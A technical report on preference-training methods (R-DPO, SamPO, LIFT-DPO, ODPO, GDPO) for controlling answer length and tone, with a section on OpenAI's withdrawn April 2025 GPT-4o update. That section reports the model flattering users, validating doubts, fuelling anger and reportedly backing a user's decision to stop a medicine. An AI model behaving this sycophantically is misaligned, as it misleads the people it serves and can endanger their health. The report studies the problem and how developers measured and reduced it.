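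Suppose α is 0.05 and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, so the length term is 1. At the start of training, the loss on this pair is 0.31 instead of 0.69, and its gradient weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.73. The pair with the shorter chosen answer therefore has 2.7 times the gradient weight of the other.

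*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used R-DPO as a baseline and reports in a footnote that the sign of the length term had to be reversed. The footnote may refer to an earlier printed version of the formula, because reversing the sign in the one above would encourage longer answers. A developer can check an implementation by confirming that pairs with a shorter chosen answer have the higher loss at the start of training.

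The effect of the per-token penalty α depends on β. For a given reward, the penalty multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(−α|y|/β). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, an extra 50 tokens make an answer about a third as likely. If β is 0.1 instead, they make it about 150 times less likely.

The formula contains no target length. If the learned reward rises by a fixed amount with each token, the penalty only makes that slope shallower or reverses it, and as in the earlier three-level example, a straight slope can't concentrate probability in the middle. A medium length can score highest if each extra token adds less reward than the one before. The penalised reward then peaks where one more token adds exactly α to the learned reward. But the developer doesn't know how the learned reward changes with length, so finding the right α means training several models and measuring them.

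### What the penalty did to length and win rate

With α at 0.01 for the dialogues and 0.05 for the summaries, the models of Park and colleagues wrote answers only a little longer than the starting model's, and the extreme lengths disappeared. GPT-4 compared the answers with the dataset's chosen ones. Adding the penalty raised the win rate slightly on the dialogues and lowered it slightly on the summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. (For this test the main text lists α values of 0.2 and 0.5 on TL;DR, where the appendix has 0.02 and 0.05.)

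Comparing models whose answers have the same average length gives stronger evidence for the penalty. Without it, a developer could shorten answers by raising β to 0.5. Penalised models with a smaller β produced answers of the same average length, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model. Raising β limits every change that training makes, including the useful ones, whereas α acts only on length.

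These experiments show that the penalty shortens answers. They didn't test whether a developer could name a length and get it. The six-model comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that a fixed α won't do this. They used α = 0.05 and β = 0.1 throughout and measured average length in tokens on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | R-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
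| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 |

In five of the six cases, R-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's, so the penalty more than cancelled the lengthening. A developer who wanted 200-token answers from the Llama 3 base model would need a smaller α and would have to find it by trial and error. Length does change gradually with α, however. For a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports average lengths of 211 words with no penalty, 204 at α = 0.01 and 187 at α = 0.1.

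### Holding a length over several rounds

As the previous section explained, repeated rounds of training can move a policy far from its starting point when each round's model becomes the next reference. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed this drift in answer length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using a separate reward model to label new pairs of answers before the second and third rounds. By the end, answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged about 5,600 characters and contained meaningless repetition.

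They then repeated the experiment with a target of around 2,000 characters, the average for the best models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Their model started at 1,376 characters, so they applied no penalty in the first round, which took it to 2,058. For the next two rounds they set α to 0.02, and the averages were 1,938 and 2,045. This is the closest that any of these penalty experiments came to a chosen medium length, but the unpenalised round happened to reach that length and the penalty only kept the model there.

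The penalised model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72% to 66% over the three rounds. The unpenalised model's score isn't reported, so the penalty may not have caused the drop.

A length penalty can also have very little effect. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), iterative DPO produced answers with an average length of 1,709. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the average only to 1,689, and R-DPO with the best α the team tried gave 1,613.

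### Does the lengthening come from the labels or the loss?

The chosen answers in most preference datasets are longer, so a model trained on them may learn to write longer answers. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the DPO loss adds a bias of its own. An answer's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one per token, so a longer answer contributes more terms. They say the loss therefore overestimates the reward gap when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. As a result, the model learns too much from long chosen answers and too little from short ones.

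Their method, SamPO, equalises the number of terms. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 60, SamPO sums over a random 60 of the 100. Averaging over tokens instead scored lower in their tests.

The sum does make length matter, but the direction of its effect is less certain than the argument suggests. Suppose every token in both answers has a log-ratio of +0.02. A 100-token chosen answer then beats a 50-token rejected answer by 1 (before multiplying by β), only because it is longer. If every token has a log-ratio of −0.02, which can happen because DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the chosen answer trails by 1. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found a pattern closer to the second case. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the DPO loss was larger when the chosen answer was longer. A larger loss means a smaller reward gap, so the gap on those pairs wasn't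 inflated.

At the start of training, every pair has the same gradient weight, so a long winner raises the probability of long answers about as much as a long loser lowers it. If the data contained equal numbers of both, these effects would roughly cancel. The sum over tokens can therefore amplify an imbalance, but only one that is already in the data or develops during training.

Liu and colleagues offer a different argument against the loss. They differentiate it with respect to each answer's probability and find that the slope is steeper for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. Training mainly raises the winner's probability when the winner is long, but when the loser is long, it mainly lowers the loser's probability and does little for the short winner. However, the difference in slope partly reflects the choice of units, because the two slopes are equal in size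 with respect to log-probabilities, which are what the loss contains.

Lu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by taking two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on each and averaged its scores on five benchmarks:

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
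|---|---|---|
| chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO did badly when the preferred answer was always the shorter one, and SamPO prevented most of the harm. This is good evidence that DPO's sum over tokens interacts harmfully with length. But the experiment measured benchmark accuracy and implicit reward, so it doesn't settle what makes answers longer.

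The lengths in their main experiments are more informative. On the full dataset, DPO raised the Tulu model's average answer from 262 tokens to 372, and SamPO raised it to 339. Equalising the token counts removed about 30% of the increase there, and between 9% and 59% in the six-model comparison. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. Not all of the reduction in the other experiments is evidence for the loss explanation, because equalising the counts also keeps part of the data's length gap out of the implicit reward.

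If the data explanation is right, training on short winners should produce short answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a case in which the chosen answers were short and the rejected ones long. The model's answers averaged 28 words before preference training and 15 after DPO. When SamPO was used instead, they shrank to 2 words, just the bare answer. The larger drop with SamPO fits the claim that DPO learns too little from short winners, but IPO also produced 2-word answers, and it doesn't sample tokens.

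Changing the labels while keeping the same candidate answers also changes the length of the trained model's answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's judgments wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained using a simple rule that the larger model's answer is better. Together, these results suggest that the labels mostly determine whether answers get longer or shorter, and that the loss affects how much the length changes.

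Neither explanation directly accounts for why a 5% gap should lead to a doubling. Park and colleagues attribute it to extrapolation. On answers from the dataset, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained models' own answers, which were often longer than anything in the data, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. The data contains no examples of answers that long losing to shorter ones because of their length, so nothing in it opposes the trend. However, some of this correlation would appear even if training had taught the model nothing about length. When a model samples an answer, the expected log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer samples tend to have higher implicit reward.

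### Putting the limit in the instruction

All of these methods try to correct a model's default length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no single right length. A question about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on where the answer will appear. The paper's method, LIFT-DPO, adds a maximum word count to the prompt and makes the preference label depend on that limit.

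Suppose annotators preferred a 200-word answer to a 100-word one. The method turns this pair into two new ones. In the first, the prompt allows 210 words, both answers comply, and the longer one still wins. In the second, the prompt sets a random limit between 100 and 200 words, so the longer answer breaks the limit and loses. If annotators had preferred the shorter answer, it would win in both.

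Unlike in ordinary length comparisons, the same answer can win or lose under these labels depending on how long an answer the user asked for. From 3,200 human-ranked pairs, the team discarded those whose answers differed by fewer than 10 words. The remaining 2,977 pairs gave 5,954 new ones, of which 1,894 have a reversed label by the stated rule. The paper reports 1,083 reversed labels, but that is its count of pairs where the shorter answer had won. The team trained the model with ordinary DPO on the original and new pairs together.

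To test the result, the team added a limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that three leading models had given to that prompt. The table shows how often each model exceeded it:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
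| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The first of these models exceeded the length limit 45% of the time when trained using R-DPO with α = 0.1. When the team cut every limit to a tenth, the violation rate approached 100% for ordinary DPO and followed a similar trend for R-DPO, but stayed below 10% for LIFT-DPO. R-DPO had made the model's answers shorter in general without making it follow the limit in the prompt.

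A maximum is still easier to satisfy than a target, because a five-word answer meets a 300-word limit. LIFT-DPO seems to have done more than shorten answers, though. The Llama 3 instruct model wrote longer answers after LIFT-DPO than after ordinary DPO, averaging 161 words rather than 143, but broke fewer limits, so general brevity can't explain its compliance. In one printed example, limits of 20, 40 and 80 words produced answers of 12, 31 and 70. But the main measure counts only answers that are too long. The team didn't train or test instructions such as "write at least 100 words", and when a prompt sets no limit, the model still answers at whatever default length it has learned.

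### When the judge likes long answers

Most of these studies measure quality by using a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and such judges tend to favour longer ones. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in its answers. In their own dialogue run, ordinary DPO's win rate stopped improving at about the time its answers had doubled in length. They suspect that the early gain came largely from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

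AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is meant to correct for this. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from length and other inputs, then removes the length term. The iteratively trained model that reached 5,600 characters had a raw win rate of 57.6% and a controlled one of 45.5%. With the length penalty, the raw rate was 50.3% and the controlled rate 50.5%. A developer who looked only at raw win rates would have picked the model with the repetitive answers.

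The correction for length is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* varied one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the word limit in the prompt. Judges also don't always favour longer answers. Lu and colleagues trained a model on the Anthropic dialogues with SimPO, a DPO variant that averages over tokens. Its answers averaged 15 tokens and were often as thin as "Sure!", yet GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's 79% of the time.

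Replacing the judge with people doesn't remove the difficulty. Ferrara and colleagues give each annotator an adjustable bias towards some attribute, such as length, and fit these biases along with the policy. They prove that the votes can be used to infer how biased annotators are relative to one another, but not how biased they are on average. If everyone prefers longer answers, the votes are equally consistent with length being valuable and with everyone overrating it, so someone has to decide which to assume. By default, their method keeps the policy's preference for the attribute at the reference model's level. On MultiPref, this removed about half of the length that DPO added, with no loss in judged quality.

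Evaluators can also define the right length without comparing answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark that gives each prompt a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that raters still consider correct, clear and complete enough. It measures how far a chatbot's answer exceeds that length. This gives evaluators a fixed reference length, which pairwise votes don't provide, but YapBench uses only prompts for which a short answer is best. For a request that could reasonably take a paragraph or a page, the shortest sufficient answer is a lower bound, and the evaluator still has to decide how much more the user wants.

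## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: combined reward signals that overshot on agreeableness

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behaviour usually called *sycophancy*. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

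Outsiders know about the training mainly from two accounts that OpenAI published, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

### What OpenAI changed

After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The model's resulting behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

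For each update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes to feedback use, memory and data freshness, among others. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so it doesn't show whether the user would have been just as happy with a less agreeable one.

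OpenAI is certain about what it changed but less certain about which change caused the sycophancy. In its first account, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, three days later, it gave an "early assessment" that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

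Neither account gives the weights or explains what the primary signal measured. They also don't describe a training run that removed only the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to find out how much it mattered.

Outside evidence supports the idea that people reward agreement. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarises a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that tested 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on personal dilemmas. The models sided with the user 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they had been right. These findings make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they don't show how strongly the thumbs data favoured agreeable answers in April 2025.

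### How the best-scoring level moves

It would be wrong to conclude that nothing in the training penalised excess, because by OpenAI's account the primary signal did. An invented example shows how a model can overshoot anyway. Suppose agreeableness runs from 0 to 10, and the primary signal gives an answer at level a a reward of −(a − 5)²/10, which is highest at 5. Each extra signal adds 0.2 points of reward per level, so it always favours more. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the level with the highest total reward is:

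| Reward signals | Best-scoring level |
|---|---|
| primary signal alone | 5 |
| primary signal and one extra | 6 |
| primary signal and three extras | 8 |
| primary signal at half weight and one extra | 7 |
| primary signal at half weight and three extras | 10 |

A team that tested each extra signal separately would see the best level shift by one each time, which might well look like an improvement. Combining all three moves the best level to 8, and also halving the primary signal's weight moves it to 10, the top of the scale. Nobody chose these levels; they are where the penalty on excess starts to outweigh the rewards for more agreeableness, or where the scale ends.

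If the primary signal ignored agreeableness, adding a single signal that rewarded it would make 10 the best level, however small that signal's weight. A combination of signals can therefore hold agreeableness at a middle level only if at least one of them penalises excess, and even then the level moves when the weights change. OpenAI's account fits the case where a penalty exists but is outweighed.

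### Why testing didn't catch it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including the ones that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests that gave the new model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it.

The A/B tests measured side-by-side preferences, patterns of use and thumbs ratings, which were also the source of the new reward signal. If users reward agreement, a model that has become too agreeable will do well on both the reward signal and the tests, so a good test result could mean either an improvement or an overshoot. Judges that favoured long answers caused the same problem in the length experiments.

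Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concern was with its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

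OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company described subtle changes that made GPT-4o "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. By Sunday it could see something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, which was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

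Restoring the old version brought back a more acceptable level of agreeableness without anyone having to specify that level. OpenAI promised to test later releases for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results were good.

### Scoring sycophancy during training

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI scored how sycophantic responses were in conversations resembling real use, and used the scores as a reward signal. The company chose further training over editing the system prompt because prompt edits have a more limited effect.

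The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of prompts meant to provoke sycophancy, where lower scores are better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. OpenAI called the traffic figures preliminary.

These are large reductions, and a score carries more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because it records how much sycophancy an answer contains. But on the published scale, lower is always better, down to zero. OpenAI doesn't disclose the signal's weight, or whether the reward kept rising until the score reached zero or levelled off at some acceptable score. Training will also remove some ordinary encouragement if the scoring counts it as mildly sycophantic, and can leave quieter kinds of agreement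 in place while the score improves if the scoring misses them.

Independent researchers have found improvements in related behaviour. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both findings concern risks to vulnerable people, so a model could improve on both and still be too agreeable or too cold in everyday conversation.

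### Too cold, then warmer

Many users thought GPT-5 was too cold. *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* (Tangermann) describes people who had got used to GPT-4o's praise and disliked the new model's brusque, short answers. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back just over a day after announcing its removal. The sycophancy penalty may have reduced warmth along with flattery, but the complaints don't show this, because GPT-5 was a new model that differed in many other ways.

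On 15 August OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. In a post on X, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), it promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", which it distinguished from flattery. It also reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Testing for sycophancy while increasing warmth is at least the right kind of check when the aim is a moderate level of warmth, but the post gave no figures for either.

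It is also unclear whether OpenAI made the model warmer through training or through a new system prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* refers to an "August 15 version" of the model, which confirms only the date of the change.

OpenAI adjusted the tone again in November, when *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a model that was "warmer by default". Asked for relaxation tips, GPT-5 went almost straight to a list, while GPT-5.1 began with "I've got you, Ron". The announcement has many examples like this but no measurement of warmth and no explanation of how OpenAI trained the new tone.

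On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, this time by changing the system prompt, according to the title of the release note. Less than three weeks later, another update made the model's tone "more measured and grounded", but OpenAI didn't say how. The company had also gone back and forth like this before the sycophancy incident. GPT-4o began using emojis more enthusiastically in January 2025, and in March early testers noticed that it was using fewer.

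OpenAI made the latest large correction on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model used in ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Tom's Guide expected the update to stop the model from starting nearly every reply with "Excellent question!" Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI had given "Good question" as an example of warmth without flattery.

Infobae reports that after this update the model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model OpenAI had used in August. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, answers became about 12% shorter, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 even after an adjustment for length. On the harder questions it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI's note about the update included no comparable results for flattery, so readers can't tell how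 much flattery the update removed.

The drop in accuracy is surprising because Ibrahim and colleagues found that models made more errors when fine-tuned to be warmer, which might suggest that a less flattering model should make fewer. The Luna comparison can't overturn their result, because OpenAI changed length and tone together and may have changed other things. It does show that a developer can't assume that reducing flattery will improve accuracy.

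### Letting users choose

OpenAI has also let users choose a tone, since a single default can't suit everyone. It made this point in its first account of the April incident, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of personalities. ChatGPT already had presets called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd when GPT-5.1 arrived, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI then renamed these and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. It also began testing direct controls for conciseness, warmth and emojis, and in December it introduced the warmth and enthusiasm settings described at the start of this report.

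OpenAI seems to have taken some care to limit the side effects of those controls. Its help page describes the less warm setting as a more neutral tone that keeps answers the same length and just as complete. The presets fix the tone less strictly, because saved memories and instructions during a conversation can override a preset or make its traits less visible, according to *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*. Two people who both choose "Friendly" may therefore get different amounts of friendliness.

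OpenAI doesn't explain in these help pages how the presets or the warmth control work. They could rely on hidden instructions, training, or both. In *Shaping your agent’s personality*, OpenAI tells outside developers that they can set a personality through written instructions, "similar to" ChatGPT's presets. This suggests that the presets also use written instructions, but doesn't establish it. Because the settings may not involve any additional training, they are weak evidence about what preference training can do.

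The effect of instructions about tone also depends on the model. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advised developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the new model is already briefer and more direct by default. An instruction that produced the right length with the old model could make the new model's answers too short. A user who has asked for "more" warmth has the same problem whenever OpenAI changes the default.

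## Labels that record how strongly an answer was preferred

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not how much. Most preference pairs likewise record only which answer won. Some developers also ask how much better the winner was. Meta's annotators for Llama 2, for example, had to say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Several training methods use labels like these to make some pairs influence the model more than others.

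### What a binary label leaves out

A binary label forces a choice even when the two answers are equally good. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave both answers roughly the same score in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. If a dataset names a winner for each of those pairs, DPO trains on the near-ties in the same way as on clear wins. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that human preference datasets seldom give annotators an "indifferent" option, apparently because dataset builders think that a tie carries no useful information.

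The size of the problem depends on the data and on who rates it. When a Google team had its PaLM 2-L model rate pairs from popular preference datasets, including TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogues, the model was at least 95% confident in most of its choices. But a model's confidence in a choice is not the same as the share of people who would agree with it.

A single label also doesn't show why annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories and found that most cases came from vague tasks or differences in response style. Standard reward modelling treats disagreement as random noise, which fits these findings badly. If half the annotators like effusive replies and half strongly dislike them, collecting more votes won't resolve the disagreement.

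Recording the share of votes helps, but it doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong, opposing ones. Ten annotators may split five to five between a warm reply and a gushing one because they hardly care which they get, or because they have strong and opposite tastes. A reply between the two might please everyone in the first case and nobody in the second.

Even a label that records how strongly an answer was preferred doesn't show whether the annotator wanted ever more of a quality or only a certain amount. Annotators of both kinds could call the warm reply "significantly better" than the neutral one.

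### A larger margin for a stronger preference

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the strength of the preference to the DPO loss. Their method, ODPO, starts from another way of describing the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose an annotator's impression of each answer is its reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the winner comes out ahead with probability σ(u), where u is again the difference between the two implicit rewards. The probability that it comes out ahead by at least Δ is σ(u − Δ). ODPO maximises this second probability:

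$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u-\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w)-\mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The scores can come from people or from a classifier, f is an increasing function, and α scales the offset. This α is unrelated to the per-token length penalty of the same name. With α = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO. R-DPO has the same form, but its offset depends on the difference in length between the two answers.

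The gradient weight on a pair is σ(Δ − u). When training starts, u is zero, so the weight is 0.5 for a pair with no offset, 0.73 for an offset of 1 and 0.27 for an offset of −1. Suppose three separate prompts each have two answers that start with equal shares, and training with β = 1 continues on each prompt until its loss reaches 0.1. The winner's share will then be 90% with no offset, 96% with an offset of 1 and 78% with an offset of −1.

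Even with an offset, the loss keeps falling after u has passed Δ if every label favours the same answer, just as the DPO loss does. Training for long enough therefore takes all three shares to 100%.

In their experiments, Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score gap as the offset. If d is the gap and α is 1, the loss on a pair is log(1 + d·exp(−u)). The initial gradient weight is d/(1 + d), which equals DPO's 0.5 when the gap is 1. Gaps below 1 have negative offsets and weaker gradients, so a gap of 0.05 has a weight of about 0.05. Although the method requires a larger margin for strong preferences, much of its effect can therefore come from requiring a smaller margin for weak ones.

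In their sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to score two sampled reviews per prompt. Negative reviews score between 0 and 0.5, and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two positive reviews differ by at most 0.5, so their pair starts with a weight of at most 0.33, compared with nearly 0.67 for a pair with one strongly positive and one strongly negative review.

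They trained models at 14 values of β, sampled from each with two random seeds, and plotted how positive the reviews were against the KL divergence from the starting model. They then counted how many points on the Pareto front came from each method. ODPO supplied 100% of them with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500, and 100% with 10,000.

With the largest dataset, the probability of positive sentiment also came close to 1, and the KL divergence was about ten times as large as with 7,500 pairs. A developer who had tuned β on the smaller dataset to get moderately positive reviews would have had to tune it again.

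For toxicity, the same team used GPT-Neo 2.7B and prompts likely to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity at any β they tried, whereas ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up, and ODPO's share of the Pareto front fell to 57%. The offset seems to have helped the model learn more from limited data, which is different from helping it stop at a chosen level.

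The evidence from human scores is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared 100 summaries from each model with human-written ones. ODPO had the higher average win rate at all five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, and the difference was significant at two of them. But when GPT-4 compared the two models directly, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 prompts, only the 62% clearly differs from an even split.

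Two further tests on film reviews show how the offset's design affects training. Models trained with a logarithmic offset reached a positivity of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those trained with the raw score gap needed a divergence of about 1 for the same result. Raising α from 0 to 1 tended to make reviews more positive and move the model further from its starting point. A developer could therefore adjust α as well as β to change the average level, again by trial and error.

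### Scaling the gradient by the label's confidence

A *soft label* is the estimated probability p̂ that the first answer is better. It could be the share of annotators who prefer that answer, or a rating model's confidence. If the preferred answer is always listed first, p̂ lies between 0.5 and 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), the Google study that used PaLM 2-L as a rater, adds p̂ to DPO by using it to weight a geometric average of the two answers' likelihoods.

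The method replaces the winner's probability with π(y₁)^p̂ · π(y₂)^(1−p̂), a weighted geometric average of the two answers' probabilities. It replaces the loser's probability with the same average but with the exponents swapped. The averages need normalising terms, which the method treats as constants and ignores. The log-ratio in the DPO loss then simplifies:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-\hat p}}{\pi(y_1)^{1-\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{\hat p}} = (2\hat p-1)\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}$$

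The reference model's probabilities simplify in the same way, so the new loss, GDPO, is DPO with u multiplied by (2p̂ − 1):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,u\big)\big]$$

The gradient of the GDPO loss with respect to u has weight (2p̂ − 1)·σ(−(2p̂ − 1)u), where p̂ is the label. For a label of 1.0, the factor 2p̂ − 1 is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. The factor falls to 0.4 for a label of 0.7 and to zero for a label of 0.5, so a pair labeled 0.5 contributes no gradient.

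The older way to use soft labels is *linear smoothing*, also called conservative DPO or cDPO. It adds p̂ times the DPO loss for the recorded winner to (1 − p̂) times the loss with the labels reversed. Its gradient weight is p̂ − σ(u). The table compares the two methods on a pair labelled 0.7, with ordinary DPO on a pair labelled 1.0 alongside:

| Reward gap u | Label 1.0, DPO | Label 0.7, GDPO | Label 0.7, linear smoothing |
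|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.28 |

Both methods begin with a weight of 0.20 on the 0.7 pair, 40% of the weight on the certain pair. Linear smoothing widens the gap only to 0.85, where the policy's implied preference is 70%, and narrows it if training goes further. GDPO keeps widening the gap, and its weight on the 0.7 pair shrinks so slowly that, once the gaps for both pairs have reached 2, it is slightly larger than the weight on the certain pair. With enough training, GDPO would push the implied preference towards 100% even for a pair labelled 0.51.

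Linear smoothing therefore has what a developer needs to avoid overshooting a known preference strength, and yet it did worse in the experiments. The team built new pairs whose labels were less one-sided than those in the standard datasets, by matching winning answers with answers from PaLM 2-L. They also made three versions of Plasma Plan, a dataset of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks. They then fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model, and compared its answers with PaLM 2-L's. These are the win rates from 2024:

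| Dataset | DPO | Linear smoothing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, few confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, mostly modest confidence | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

GDPO's lead over DPO is consistent but small, between 1.5 and 2.7 percentage points. PaLM 2-L supplied the training labels, wrote the opposing answers and judged the results, so part of the lead may reflect that model's biases. The team leaves majority votes by real people to future work.

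The study uses a simulation with 100 possible actions to explain linear smoothing's poor results. The reward rose steadily from the first action to the last, and the training data clustered around actions 20 and 70. Linear smoothing fitted the preferences accurately but left the most likely action in the low-reward region. DPO and GDPO moved more probability to the high-reward actions. The study treats this as an advantage, because language models often pick the most likely output and the best outputs had the highest reward. It would not have been an advantage if the developer had wanted an intermediate action, such as action 50.

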